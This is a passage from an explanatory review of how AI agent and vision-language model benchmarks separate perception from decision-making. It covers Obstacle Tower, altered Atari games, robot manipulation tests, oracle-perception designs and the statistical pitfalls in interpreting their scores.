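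There is other evidence that the trouble with Ancient was visual. In all three training runs, the agent improved first in Modern, then in Industrial and last in Ancient, and the difference appeared before it had reached any keys. The researchers suggest that Modern may have stronger contrasts, which would make objects easier to pick out, and that the network may have been too small to handle three themes, so it learned features suited to the easiest one. They did not test an agent trained on Ancient alone, which should do well if the network was too small but still struggle if brown keys on brown floors are just hard to see.

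Their observations of the agent's other habits also come with explanations that they did not test:

- The agent constantly turned left and right as it walked. The researchers think that it was sweeping the camera around to gather information, because it had no memory beyond the last three images. It is also possible that the policy gave similar probabilities to both turns, in which case choosing between them at random would look the same.
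- It occasionally got stuck on the corner of a door and kept pressing forward. The training schedule had gradually reduced the bonus for unpredictable play to zero, which may have left the agent too set in its choices to try anything else.
- It did not collect time orbs on purpose and did not play differently when time was running out. The researchers suspect the same cause as for its attempts on locked doors without a key, a network that made too little use of these direct inputs.

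Testing these ideas would require changing one feature of the agent while keeping the tower the same. For example, the researchers could have kept the bonus above zero and counted how often the agent got stuck.

### Changing only the picture

Obstacle Tower's themes alter several things at once, so other researchers have built tests that change only a task's appearance. *Measuring Visual Generalization in Continuous Control from Pixels* (Grigsby and Qi, 2020) is an early example. It uses a standard set of simulated physical tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk, and randomly varies the lighting, camera position, body colours, floor and background while keeping the physics the same. Grigsby and Qi trained agents on the original graphics, then tested them with each change separately and with all the changes together.

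The task in the table is to swing a ball on a string into a cup, and the highest possible score is 1,000. Both agents trained on randomly shifted copies of each image, a common way to make a network less dependent on exact pixel positions. One agent's training images also had randomly shuffled colours.

| Change | Shifted images | Shifted images with shuffled colours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 935 | 956 |
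| Lighting | 919 | 955 |
| Camera | 873 | 890 |
| Body colour | 261 | 928 |
| Floor | 147 | 949 |
| Background | 119 | 509 |
| All five | 103 | 322 |

Changing the floor's pattern, which is irrelevant to the task, cut the score of the agent trained without colour shuffling by 84%. Colour shuffling almost eliminated this weakness but only partly corrected the sensitivity to backgrounds. An agent's sensitivity to a feature therefore depends on its training as well as on the task. Camera changes likewise did the most harm to an agent that had not trained on shifted images, and Grigsby and Qi suggest that shifting an image resembles moving the camera slightly.

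They also checked that the problem lay in how the network processed the image. They drew the same scene with hundreds of different floors and recorded the list of numbers the network computed from each picture. If the floor did not affect this processing, the list would never change. The list varied much less for agents trained with randomised colours, which were also the agents that coped with new floors.

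In *RL-ViGen*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested eight algorithms on a wider range of tasks, including driving, indoor navigation and controlling a robot hand. No algorithm was best throughout. One that had learned from a large collection of photographs did best at indoor navigation but worse in dark driving scenes. Another, which focused on the most important pixels, handled large camera movements well but did badly in first-person views full of objects.

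Two of the driving results show how easily such tests can mislead. All the algorithms did badly when agents trained on highways had to drive on narrow roads and roundabouts and through tunnels. But the test also set the weather to heavy rain at sunset, so the weather may have caused some of the drop. One algorithm, DrQ, held up fairly well under new weather and lighting, but Yuan and colleagues suspect that it had learned to take much the same actions whatever the image showed, in which case changing the image would have had little effect.

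### Easier versions of Atari games

Most of these tests make a task harder or at least stranger. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) introduced a tool that can make Atari games easier. Nobody outside the companies that own the games can edit their code, so the tool overwrites values in the console's memory while a game runs. For example, it can freeze the cars in Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road.

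Delfosse and colleagues also trained separate PPO agents on the altered games, a check that the studies of Obstacle Tower lacked. Each agent trained for 10 million frames, and the scores are averages over three runs.

| Game | Change | Trained and tested on original | Trained on original, tested on altered | Trained and tested on altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | Player can punch with only one arm | 91 | 2 | 82 |
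| Freeway | All cars have the same colour | 31 | 25 | 33 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Pong | Opponent stands still after hitting the ball | 16 | −13 | 18 |
| Donkey Kong | No barrels to avoid | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or falling coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |

In the first four games, agents trained on the altered version did about as well as agents trained on the original. The altered versions were therefore not much harder for PPO to learn, so the drops in the middle column came from agents relying on some feature of the original.

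In Pong, agents lost badly once the opponent's paddle stopped moving. The computer opponent normally follows the ball up and down, so the height of its paddle is a good guide to the height of the ball, and the agents had learned to use it. Delfosse and colleagues point out that maps of which pixels influenced the network would not have revealed this, because they highlight the ball and both paddles, as anyone would expect from a good player. Failures like this can be hard to match to an ability, because the agents could see the ball and move their own paddle well enough but had learned to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

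Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended the comparison to more algorithms and many more people. They tested agents that had trained on the original games for 200 million frames, the usual budget, and they kept sticky actions on. They also recruited people online, 128 of whom provided usable data. Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played an altered version for 15. The table shows scores before and after the change, with IMPALA as the agent that held up best on average:

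| Game | Change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | Player's character is red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −2.8 → −0.9 |
| Freeway | Cars stand still | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Pong | Opponent stands still after hitting the ball | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| River Raid | Player can shoot only at unavoidable obstacles | 16,186 → 933 | 17,421 → 1,656 | 2,407 → 13,223 |
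| Space Invaders | Shields moved three pixels to the right | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |

People improved in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where it replaced the maze. Even IMPALA lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15.

The people's gains are less certain than the agents' losses. Everybody played the original game first, so some of the improvement may come from practice. Each game had only eight or nine players, who were beginners with a lot of room to improve. Blüml and colleagues report the percentage change in how far a player's score is above that of a random player. In Pong, random play scores about −20.6 in both versions, and people went from 5.4 points above random to 8.4, which is a 55% improvement even though they still lost heavily.

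A PPO agent that beat the computer at boxing by 99 points did no better than random play when its character was red, so it had not learned boxing the way a person does. Other agents in the study received a list of the objects on the screen and their positions instead of the raw picture. Colour changes hardly affected these agents, but most still performed much worse when the gameplay changed, so better vision alone would not have fixed the problem.

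The exact form of an alteration can change which agent scores higher. In another version of Freeway, which the researchers label "stop all cars edge", the cars also stand still, but PPO scored 39, against 8 in the version in the table, and IMPALA scored 11, against 35. A researcher who had tried only the "edge" version could have reported that PPO copes with stationary traffic and IMPALA doesn't, while one who had tried only the version in the table could have reported the reverse.

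### When the skill transfers and the goal does not

Kangaroo and Donkey Kong need a different explanation, because agents scored 0 there even when they had trained on the altered version. In Kangaroo, the player earns points for guiding a mother kangaroo to her baby at the top of the screen and for punching the monkeys that attack her. When the monkeys and coconuts were removed, people walked safely to the baby. According to Delfosse and colleagues, the agents had never learned to finish the level because they had not come across the reward for it in training. The score of 0 is therefore not good evidence that the agents had lost a skill, since they had been collecting points in a way that the altered game no longer allowed.

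A better-known case comes from CoinRun, where training on more levels had reduced memorisation. In a later experiment, recounted by Delfosse and colleagues, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agents still ran and jumped competently but headed for the end of the level instead of the coin. Training on more levels of the same kind does not fix this fault.

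Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's skills carry over to the new situation but it pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended. The training levels could not have prevented this, because "get the coin" and "get to the end" earned the same reward in every level, so an agent could learn either.

An agent that runs past the coin gets the same score as one that falls into a pit on the way, although only the first has good control. Something similar may have happened in Obstacle Tower, where the agent in *Obstacle Tower Without Human Demonstrations* tended to go through any door it saw, even one that led back towards the start of the floor. Going through doors usually leads upwards, so the agent may have learned to approach doors instead of looking for the exit. Poor memory would produce the same behaviour. An experimenter could distinguish the two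 explanations by building floors with many useless doors close to a visible exit.

### Robots that seem to understand instructions

Recent work on robots uses the same method on a larger scale. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the alphabet soup", and outputs movements for a robot arm. Developers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated table-top tasks, and many succeed in more than 90% of attempts. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) argues that such scores mostly reflect memorised links between scenes and movements.

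Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, took ten models and changed one of seven features at a time. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts for four of the models:

| Model | Original | New camera position | New starting pose of the arm | Reworded instruction | New lighting | New background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 |
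| π₀ | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 80.1 | 87.9 | 90.4 |

These four models score within 3.3 points of each other on the original tasks, but their scores range from 4.3% to 59.7% with a new camera position.

The models did fairly well with reworded instructions because they hardly used the instructions, not because they understood them. When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero. The models often went for the original object because they had learned what to do in each scene.

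A second camera on the robot's wrist, rather than good vision, also helps explain some models' good results with new lighting, because lighting changes hardly affect its close-up view. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three of these models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts. When both cameras were blacked out, the models almost always failed.

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, November 2026) reports a larger set of tests, in which seven models faced 22 alterations, including blurred images, delayed commands and false readings of the arm's position. Each model made 200 attempts at each of three strengths of every alteration, or 13,200 altered attempts in total. Success rates ranged from 79% to 97% on the unaltered tasks, and averaged between 40% and 63% with the alterations. GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA both succeeded 95% of the time on the unaltered tasks, but 57%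 and 50% of the time, respectively, with the alterations.

These averages depend on which alterations the designers included. Ten of the 22 concern vision and only two concern the surroundings, so a model that handles visual changes well gains more than one that handles clutter well. The results for each alteration are more useful but can also be hard to interpret. OpenVLA-OFT kept about two thirds of its success under some other changes to its instructions, yet kept less than 1% when Chen and colleagues added irrelevant text. A model whose actions did not depend on the text at all could not have failed like this. The two studies may have used differently trained versions of the model, or the extra text may disturb the network even though it does not use the meaning of the words. Either way, neither "understands language" nor "ignores language" describes the model very well.

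Varying the strength of an alteration helps to check that it is causing the drop in success. OpenVLA-OFT kept 60% of its success with mild motion blur, 29% with medium blur and 2% with strong blur, as one would expect if blur was the problem. Another model, TBD-VLA, kept about 68% at all three strengths. Even mild blur may have removed a detail that the model needed, but the loss could also come from another difference between the altered and unaltered runs, which would be worth checking for.

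After the camera moves, an agent may still recognise an object but fail to choose the movement that will reach it, so better vision is not always the best remedy. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes a model that expresses the arm's movements relative to the camera's view instead of in fixed room coordinates. This mainly changes the network's output, not how it processes images. On the LIBERO-Plus tests, the change brought the largest improvements with new camera positions and new starting poses.

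### Changing two features together

Chen and colleagues deliberately changed one feature in each run, which ties every loss to a single cause. The drawback is that this design can't detect interactions, in which two changes together do more or less harm than their separate effects would suggest. Suppose that an agent in Obstacle Tower passes floors at these rates:

| | Familiar theme | New theme |
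|---|---|---|
| No locked doors | 95% | 85% |
| Locked doors | 85% | 40% |

An experimenter who starts from the familiar theme without locked doors, and either changes the theme or adds locked doors, sees the pass rate fall from 95% to 85% each time and concludes that neither feature matters much. If the effects were independent, the agent would pass 0.85 × 0.85 / 0.95 = 76% of floors with both changes. It passes only 40%, which suggests a specific problem that appears only when both changes are made, such as not recognising keys in unfamiliar colours.

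A factorial design tests every combination, as this table does. Fei and colleagues propose a measure for pairs of changes that they call the compositionality gap. If s₀₀ is the success rate with neither change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with one change each, and s₁₁ the rate with both, their formula simplifies to

(s₀₀ × s₁₁ − s₁₀ × s₀₁) / (s₀₀ + s₁₀ + s₀₁ + s₁₁)²

The gap is zero when the effects multiply, as they do in the simple model of the tower with independent abilities. A negative gap means the combination is harder than the separate effects imply. In the example, the gap is (0.95 × 0.40 − 0.85 × 0.85) / 3.05² = −0.037.

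Grigsby and Qi's results show that interactions between changes are hard to predict. For the agent with shuffled colours in the ball-and-cup task, multiplying the separate losses predicts a score of about 457 with all five changes, but the agent scored 322. For the same kind of agent balancing a pole on a cart, this method predicts 333, and the agent scored 359. The predictions are rough, because even a hopeless agent gets some points in both tasks, but the prediction was close for the pole task and much too high for ball-and-cup.

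The number of tests needed rises quickly as researchers combine changes. Researchers can set four features separately in Obstacle Tower 2.0, so a full factorial design with a familiar and an unfamiliar value for each needs 2⁴ = 16 versions, which is manageable. Chen and colleagues' 22 alterations form 231 pairs. With three strengths for each alteration and 200 attempts per combination, testing every pair would take 415,800 attempts for each model, compared with 13,200 for testing each alteration alone.

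*Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks* (Zhou, Watson and colleagues, September 2026) varied action and perception separately and then together. It tested agents with world models, networks that predict how a scene will change after each action. The agents learned a series of simple robot tasks, then a final task that combined them. In the action version, an agent might learn to pick up a cube and to place one, and then have to do both. In the perception version, the movements stayed roughly the same while the colours of the objects or containers changed. In the full version, both the movements and the objects differed.

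Forgetting measures how much the agents' scores on earlier tasks fell as they learned new ones, on a scale where an expert program scores 100. Reuse measures how much faster they learned the final task than an agent starting from scratch.

| World model | Measure | Action | Perception | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Forgetting (lower is better) | 5.9 | 11.8 | 30.1 |
| DreamerV3 | Reuse (higher is better) | 21.6 | 24.5 | 15.5 |
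| TD-MPC2 | Forgetting (lower is better) | 32.2 | 57.8 | 68.7 |
| TD-MPC2 | Reuse (higher is better) | 16.8 | −1.9 | 1.5 |

When both kinds of change came together, DreamerV3 forgot more than 17.7, the sum of its figures for the separate changes. TD-MPC2 forgot less than its sum of 90, but it had little room left to get worse. Zhou and colleagues explain the pattern by where each change enters the network. They say new movements affect only the part that predicts what happens next, while new colours affect the part that processes images, which then passes unfamiliar input to the predictor.

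Each column averages two different series of tasks, so the columns are not a strict factorial comparison. Some of those tasks may be harder than others. The separation is also imperfect, because one of the perception series ends with stacking two blocks, which requires more careful placement than the tasks before it.

Zhou and colleagues also ran a two-by-two comparison in which they changed the agents instead of the tasks. They tested TD-MPC2 and a modular version of it that adds new components for each task and freezes the old ones. They trained each agent with an ordinary image-processing network, which kept changing as the agent learned, and with one that they had trained beforehand and frozen. With the frozen network, forgetting was 3.9 for the modular agent and 35 for TD-MPC2. With the ordinary network, the two were about equal. If the researchers had used only the ordinary network,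 they would have concluded that modular design does not reduce forgetting, when in fact its benefit depended on stable vision.

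## Experiments that separate seeing from deciding

An agent that plays badly when the colours change may have failed to recognise what is on the screen, or it may have recognised everything and chosen the wrong move. Altering the game does not show which happened, because the agent has to see and decide in every version. Researchers have tested this more directly by giving the agent correct information about the scene, called oracle perception, and measuring how much better it plays. They have also stopped the game and asked the agent what it sees and what it would do next.

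### Playing through a written program

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?*, built the most detailed test of oracle perception. Their benchmark, PlayScriptBench, has 16 browser games, including Flappy Bird, Snake, Tetris and 2048. The model doesn't choose the moves as the game goes along. It writes a computer program that plays by itself, in four stages:

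1. **Explore.** The model reads the rules and writes a short script that tries out the controls. A second call to the model summarises the screenshots from that run.
2. **Perception.** The model writes a function that takes a screenshot and returns a list of facts, such as the height of the bird and the position of the next gap between the pipes.
3. **Interface.** The model writes helper functions that put those facts into a form a player can use, such as which obstacle is nearest.
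4. **Strategy.** The model writes the program that chooses the actions, using the functions from the perception and interface stages.

Tong and colleagues grade perception by the share of facts the function gets right, within a tolerance, on a set of test screenshots. In Flappy Bird, the bird's position may be off by up to 8 pixels. They grade the interface by the share of helper functions that return the right answer, and average the two grades into an observation score. The strategy score comes from the points the program earns over ten runs, rescaled for each game so that the worst of the 13 models gets 0 and the best gets 1.

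The strategy test normally replaces the model's own perception and helper functions with correct ones. The program then receives accurate facts about every frame, so it can't play badly because it misread the screen. Two models were also tested without this help. They were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which had the joint highest observation score, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, which had the highest strategy score.

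| What the strategy program receives | GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Correct facts and correct helper functions | 0.255 | 0.600 |
| Correct facts, no helper functions | 0.036 | 0.120 |
| The model's own facts and helper functions | 0.013 | 0.052 |

When they used their own functions, Luna lost 95% of its strategy score and Qwen lost 91%. Tong and colleagues conclude that strategy depends closely on the quality of perception. But the scores fell by 86% and 80% even when the programs had correct facts and lacked only the helper functions. The oracle therefore helps by organising what the program sees as well as by reporting it correctly. Measuring how much of the loss comes from misreading the screen would require combining correct facts with the model's own helper functions.

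### Why multiplying the parts gives too high a score

Tong and colleagues also report a joint score, calculated by multiplying the observation score by the strategy score for each game and averaging the products over the 16 games. This resembles the multiplicative model of the tower, in which an agent needs every ability at once. The joint score was 0.134 for Luna and 0.265 for Qwen. When the models played using their own perception, they scored 0.013 and 0.052, so the joint score overstated Luna's play about tenfold and Qwen's about fivefold.

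The product is too high because it uses the observation score, which is the fraction of facts the agent gets right, in place of the vision value, which in the tower model is the fraction of floors the agent sees well enough to pass. Suppose a Flappy Bird program reads ten facts from each screenshot and gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It has a completely correct description of only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the screenshots. If it instead always gets only the same fact wrong, such as the height of the next gap, its score is still 0.9, but the bird is likely to hit the first pipe in every run.

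Tong and colleagues found both problems. In Knife Hit, a game about throwing knives at a turning target, one model's perception function got 74% of the facts right, but its helper functions got only 3% of their answers right. In Doodle Jump, GLM-4.6V's perception function was 85% accurate, but its helper functions scored 0. The perception function had failed on some screens, such as the game-over screen, and the helper functions crashed when they received nothing.

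The tower model suggests that dividing a model's score without the oracle by its score with it is a better way to estimate how useful the model's perception is for play. This ratio is 0.05 for Luna and 0.09 for Qwen, whereas the observation score ranked Luna higher (0.53 against 0.47). This is only one pair of models, and rescaled points do not behave exactly like pass rates, but the result shows that a separate test of perception can accurately measure how well a model reads screenshots and still poorly predict how well it plays.

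Tong and colleagues prefer the oracle scores because, without the oracle, most models score too close to zero to be ranked. That is a good reason to use oracle scores to compare strategies. But they also cite the average joint score, 0.155, as evidence of how far models are from mastering the games end to end, and it makes the models look much closer than they are.

### What these scores leave out

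A strategy score of 1 means only that no other model in the group did better. In Flappy Bird, the best programs averaged one point. In Chrome Dino, where the player jumps over obstacles, the 13 averages all lay between 44.3 and 50.3, and some programs' scores varied by about four points from run to run. Rescaling stretches that six-point range to 0 to 1. The group also lacked some of the strongest models. It included two of Anthropic's Sonnet models but none of its larger Opus or Fable models, and two Gemini Flash models but no Gemini Pro.

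"Perception" in this benchmark also includes writing image-processing code. A common mistake was to guess the wrong range of numbers for a colour such as yellow. A model can make this mistake even if it easily recognises a yellow bird in a picture.

Qwen's results suggest that this matters a great deal. For comparison, Tong and colleagues had Qwen play the games in the ordinary way, looking at a new screenshot every tenth of a second of play and naming an action. It scored 0.357, about seven times the 0.052 its program scored with its own perception functions. Qwen could therefore see well enough to play much better than its code did, so the fall from 0.600 to 0.052 is poor evidence about how well it sees.

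Across the 13 models, the observation and strategy scores correlated at 0.34. Tong and colleagues take this as confirmation that the scores measure largely independent abilities. With so few models, though, the data are consistent with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.3 and 0.75, so the abilities could be unrelated or closely linked.

### Adding one aid at a time

*lmgame-Bench* (2025) applies the same idea to models that choose each move themselves. Its harness has two aids that researchers can switch on and off separately. In grid games, the perception aid reads object positions from the game's own data and lists them in text. The memory aid records recent moves and adds notes on which actions to avoid. The table shows average scores over three runs in Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) and 2048 (a game of sliding numbered tiles together).

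| Game | Model | No aid | Memory only | Perception only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | o4-mini | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Sokoban | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| Sokoban | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Sokoban | GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2048 | Llama 4 Maverick | 45 | 98 | 74 | 106 |
| 2048 | GPT-4o | 70 | 107 | 73 | 107 |

In Sokoban, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro could plan much better than their unaided scores implied, because misreading the board had lowered those scores. GPT-4o scored zero even when given the correct positions, so better perception alone would not have been enough for it. Testing only GPT-4o would have suggested that perception doesn't matter in this game.

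The gains in 2048 are less impressive than they look because random moves average about 100 points. The memory aid lifted GPT-4o from worse than random to slightly better. A stronger model, o3, writes the aid's notes, so some of the gain may come from o3's reasoning rather than from memory.

Without the aids, 40% of the runs by models that accept images did no better than random play, which makes the models hard to rank. With the aids, about 87% of runs beat random play. The aids make the benchmark better at comparing models, but they change what it measures, as the choice of harness did in ARC-AGI-3.

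An earlier benchmark, *BALROG* (2024), compared text and image input by testing models in six game environments. The models did worse when given images. The paper concluded that vision-language models have severe problems with decision-making. The result fits that explanation, but a model that decides well and misreads the images would also do worse.

### Counting the failures that each remedy fixes

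Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, improve each ability in turn and count how many of a model's mistakes disappear. They call the method PARA, for Perception and Reasoning Attribution. They used it on questions about still pictures, not on games, with four models and 17 benchmarks. It starts from the questions that a model gets wrong, and tries two remedies:

- **Better perception.** A stronger model describes the picture in detail without seeing the question. The original model then answers the question with the help of this description.
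- **Better reasoning.** The original model describes the picture without seeing the question. The stronger model then answers the question from that description alone. A success counts only if the stronger model can also answer from the picture itself.

The method works only if a model's descriptions keep most of what it sees. To check this, Yang and colleagues had each model answer questions from its own descriptions instead of the pictures. Average accuracy fell by 0.1 to 3.4 points, depending on the model, so the descriptions lose little information.

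The results for the smallest model, Qwen3-VL-2B, on a general benchmark called MME show why it is often wrong to ask which ability caused a failure. Better perception fixed 55% of its mistakes and better reasoning fixed 70%. These add up to more than 100% because the two groups overlap. The published figures imply roughly this breakdown:

| What fixed the mistake | Share of mistakes |
|---|---|
| Either remedy, on its own | 51% |
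| Only better reasoning | 19% |
| Only better perception | 4% |
| Neither | 26% |

For half of the mistakes, then, poor vision and poor reasoning are equally good explanations. A clearer description makes the reasoning easier, and a better reasoner can manage with a vaguer description. The two abilities therefore partly compensate for each other, as in the earlier case where abilities add rather than multiply. The last row would include mistakes that need both remedies at once, along with mistakes on questions too hard for the stronger models.

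The balance also depends on the model. On the same benchmark, better perception fixed 79% of the mistakes of Google's Gemma-3-27B and better reasoning fixed 51%, whereas better reasoning fixed more of Qwen3-VL-2B's mistakes than better perception did. On MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems meant to test reasoning, better perception fixed more mistakes than better reasoning for all four models. However, about three quarters or more of the mistakes on MathVista were fixed by neither remedy.

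The method probably exaggerates the value of perception. Yang and colleagues used two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and tried each description with and without the picture. The original model therefore had up to four chances to correct a mistake, whereas the reasoning remedy had two. Random guessing among four options would produce at least one right answer 68% of the time in four tries, and 44% of the time in two. The models were not guessing blindly, but some of their successes must have been luck. The samples were small, at 200 questions per benchmark, so a model that answers three quarters correctly leaves only about 50 mistakes to study.

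Reinforcement learning improved models less on benchmarks where better perception would have fixed more of their mistakes, which suggests that PARA measures something real. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that current training methods improve reasoning more than perception.

The equivalent in a game would be to save the moment just before each of an agent's failures and replay it twice. In Obstacle Tower, one replay could give the agent the positions of the key and the locked door, and the other could give it a better route. This would be harder than with still pictures, because the mistake behind a failure may have begun several rooms earlier.

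### When slow answers look like bad decisions

A model may see a falling rock, decide correctly to step aside, and still lose because the rock lands before its answer arrives. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) tested models on ten popular 1990s games that kept running while the models thought. Its "Lite" version pauses the game until the model answers.

The best two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 0.48% of the full benchmark and 1.6% of the Lite version, but pausing did not cause this threefold difference. Both models got through 4.8% of Kirby's Dream Land in both versions and scored 0 on every other game. The full benchmark averages scores over ten games and the Lite version over three, so 4.8/10 becomes 0.48 and 4.8/3 becomes 1.6.

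Pausing did help GPT-4o, which scored 0% on Kirby in real time and 4.8% with pauses. Zhang and colleagues also tracked progress between checkpoints by hand, and found that pausing helped even in Doom II, where no model reached the first checkpoint. Each model had only one run per game. The models were from early 2025, and Claude Fable 5 has since finished *Pokémon FireRed* from the screen alone.

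Speed is not the only limit. GameWorld has 170 tasks in 34 browser games that also pause. The best general model listed in *What Makes a Good Move?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) succeeded at about 21% of these tasks, compared with 55% for human novices and 77% for experts.

Their own experiment separates seeing from deciding in an unusual way, by training only the deciding. They collected 1,024 situations from 2048, tested every possible move in each by playing on for a few turns, and trained models to prefer the moves that led to more points. The smallest model's average progress across all 34 games rose from 13% to 37%. Better vision probably doesn't explain the gain, because the board in 2048 is easy to read and the training rewarded only the choice of move. The training also penalised answers in the wrong format, so some of the gain may come from the model learning to give valid commands.

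Most of the tests in this section pause the game, so slow responses can't explain bad play. The pause also makes the tests less informative for anyone who needs an agent to act in real time. A model that leads in a paused game may be useless for driving a car if it takes ten seconds to answer.

### Asking questions beside the game

The second method leaves the game unchanged and tests each skill with its own questions or exercises. Zhang and colleagues wrote three small games to do this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro both clicked on all ten targets in the first, so they could find an object on the screen and point at it. But Claude dragged an object along a drawn path in only one of ten levels, and Gemini never did. One of the researchers completed all three games through the same interface, which rules out a fault in the controls.

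AtariBench has models play 20 Atari games. Fu and colleagues, who built it, went further and wrote 50 multiple-choice questions about moments from ten of the games. Twenty questions are about perception, 20 are about motion and ten are about decisions, and each decision question has a short and a long version. In Fishing Derby, where two players fish from opposite sides of a lake, the questions include how many yellow fish there are, which way the deepest fish on the left is moving, and which way the line should move to catch it. Each model answered every version five times.

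| Model and reasoning setting | Perception | Motion | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 100% | 69% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low | 98% | 64% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4, low | 91% | 74% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, low | 61% | 65% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, off | 88% | 51% | 48% |

Across the 11 combinations of model and setting, accuracy ranged from 61% to 100% on perception, from 47% to 74% on motion and from 48% to 94% on decisions. The models are probably good at recognising objects and bad at seeing how they move, but the three sets of scores aren't strictly comparable. The Fishing Derby question about how the line is moving has nine possible answers and the decision question has two, so a guess is much more likely to be right on the decision question.

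This may also explain how GPT-5.4 could do better on decisions than on motion. To catch a fish to the left of the line, a model often only needs to know that the fish is on the left. The decision questions also name the target, whereas during play a model has to choose one before it can work out how to reach it.

A model can score fairly well on such questions and still play poorly. Gemini 3.1 Pro made about 140 decisions in each 30-second run of a game. If it were right 80% of the time, roughly its score on the questions, about 28 of those decisions would be wrong.

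The specialist PPO agents that beat the general models on most of these games output only joystick moves and cannot answer questions. The same is true of the agents that climbed Obstacle Tower in 2019. To separate seeing from deciding in these agents, a researcher has to change the game or the information the agent receives.

### Failures during play

To learn about mistakes in actual play, Fu and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judge 300 turns from three of the models. It saw the images, the player's stated reasoning, the chosen actions and what happened next. It found failures in 106 turns and gave each a main cause:

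| Main cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| Motion or predicting a path | 41 |
| Decision and control | 27 |
| Position of objects relative to each other | 19 |
| Failing to see or identify an object | 15 |
| Exploration or understanding the rules | 4 |

The judge answered 93% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, more than any of the models it was judging. But on the perception questions it scored 88%, below Gemini 3.1 Pro (100%) and GPT-5.4 (91%), so it may have misread some images that those models had read correctly. It also had to choose one main cause for each failure, although the PARA results suggest that many failures have more than one.

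A follow-up experiment showed that even a sensible label can be misleading. In one turn of Freeway, GPT-5.4 described a car as being to the right of the chicken when the car had already crossed to the left. The description matched earlier images in the same prompt, so the model may have read the images correctly but confused an earlier position with the current one, even though the mistake looks like an error of perception.

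Fu and colleagues took 28 cases in which a model had got the position of something wrong and asked it again, both with the complete history and with only the current image. The error persisted in 11 cases (39.3%) with the history and in 3 (10.7%) with only the image. The published odds ratio implies that ten cases went wrong only with the history, two only without it, and one in both conditions. If the history made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

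This is good evidence that old images cause some of the errors, but it doesn't show that models would play better without a history. The experiment only used turns in which the model had failed with a history, so it left out turns in which the history had helped. A model needs earlier images to tell which way a ball is moving.

Not every misreading leads to a bad move. In a separate sample of 100 failed turns by GPT-5.4, the judge attributed 66 to a wrong idea of where things were or how they were moving, and 15 to poor planning from a correct idea. Of the 66 misreadings, 46 led to a wrong action. In the others, the action was still reasonable or the link between the misreading and a bad action was unclear. A model that chooses each move afresh can recover from a misreading, but a PlayScriptBench program that always looks for the wrong shade of yellow can't.

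### Scores that tell models apart

Before relying on their 20 games, Fu and colleagues checked that each one could distinguish between models. They applied three statistical tests to the scores in each game:

- The best model must beat random play by a large margin that is unlikely to be due to chance.
- The top quarter of the models must beat the bottom quarter by a large margin.
- Differences between models must account for at least 14% of the variation in scores, and must be unlikely to be due to chance.

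The scores passed at least two of the tests in 18 of the games and one test in the other two. Many benchmarks lack this check, which is useful because a game in which every model plays at random can't be used to compare them.

These tests show that the differences between models are real, but not what causes them, so passing the tests doesn't mean that a game measures a particular ability. If a group of models planned equally well and differed only in vision, their scores could still pass all three tests in a game such as PacMan, whose main skill Fu and colleagues classify as "route planning", because the models with better vision would avoid more ghosts. Differences in response format or in knowledge of Atari games could have the same effect.

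### Doing the task and knowing that it is done

Some abilities go unnoticed because benchmarks don't score them separately. In Obstacle Tower, the agent doesn't have to judge whether it has finished a floor, because reaching the exit takes it to the next one. A household robot told to turn on a lamp has to notice that the lamp is on and stop. In most tests of such robots, one that turns on the lamp and wanders off gets the same failing score as one that never finds it.

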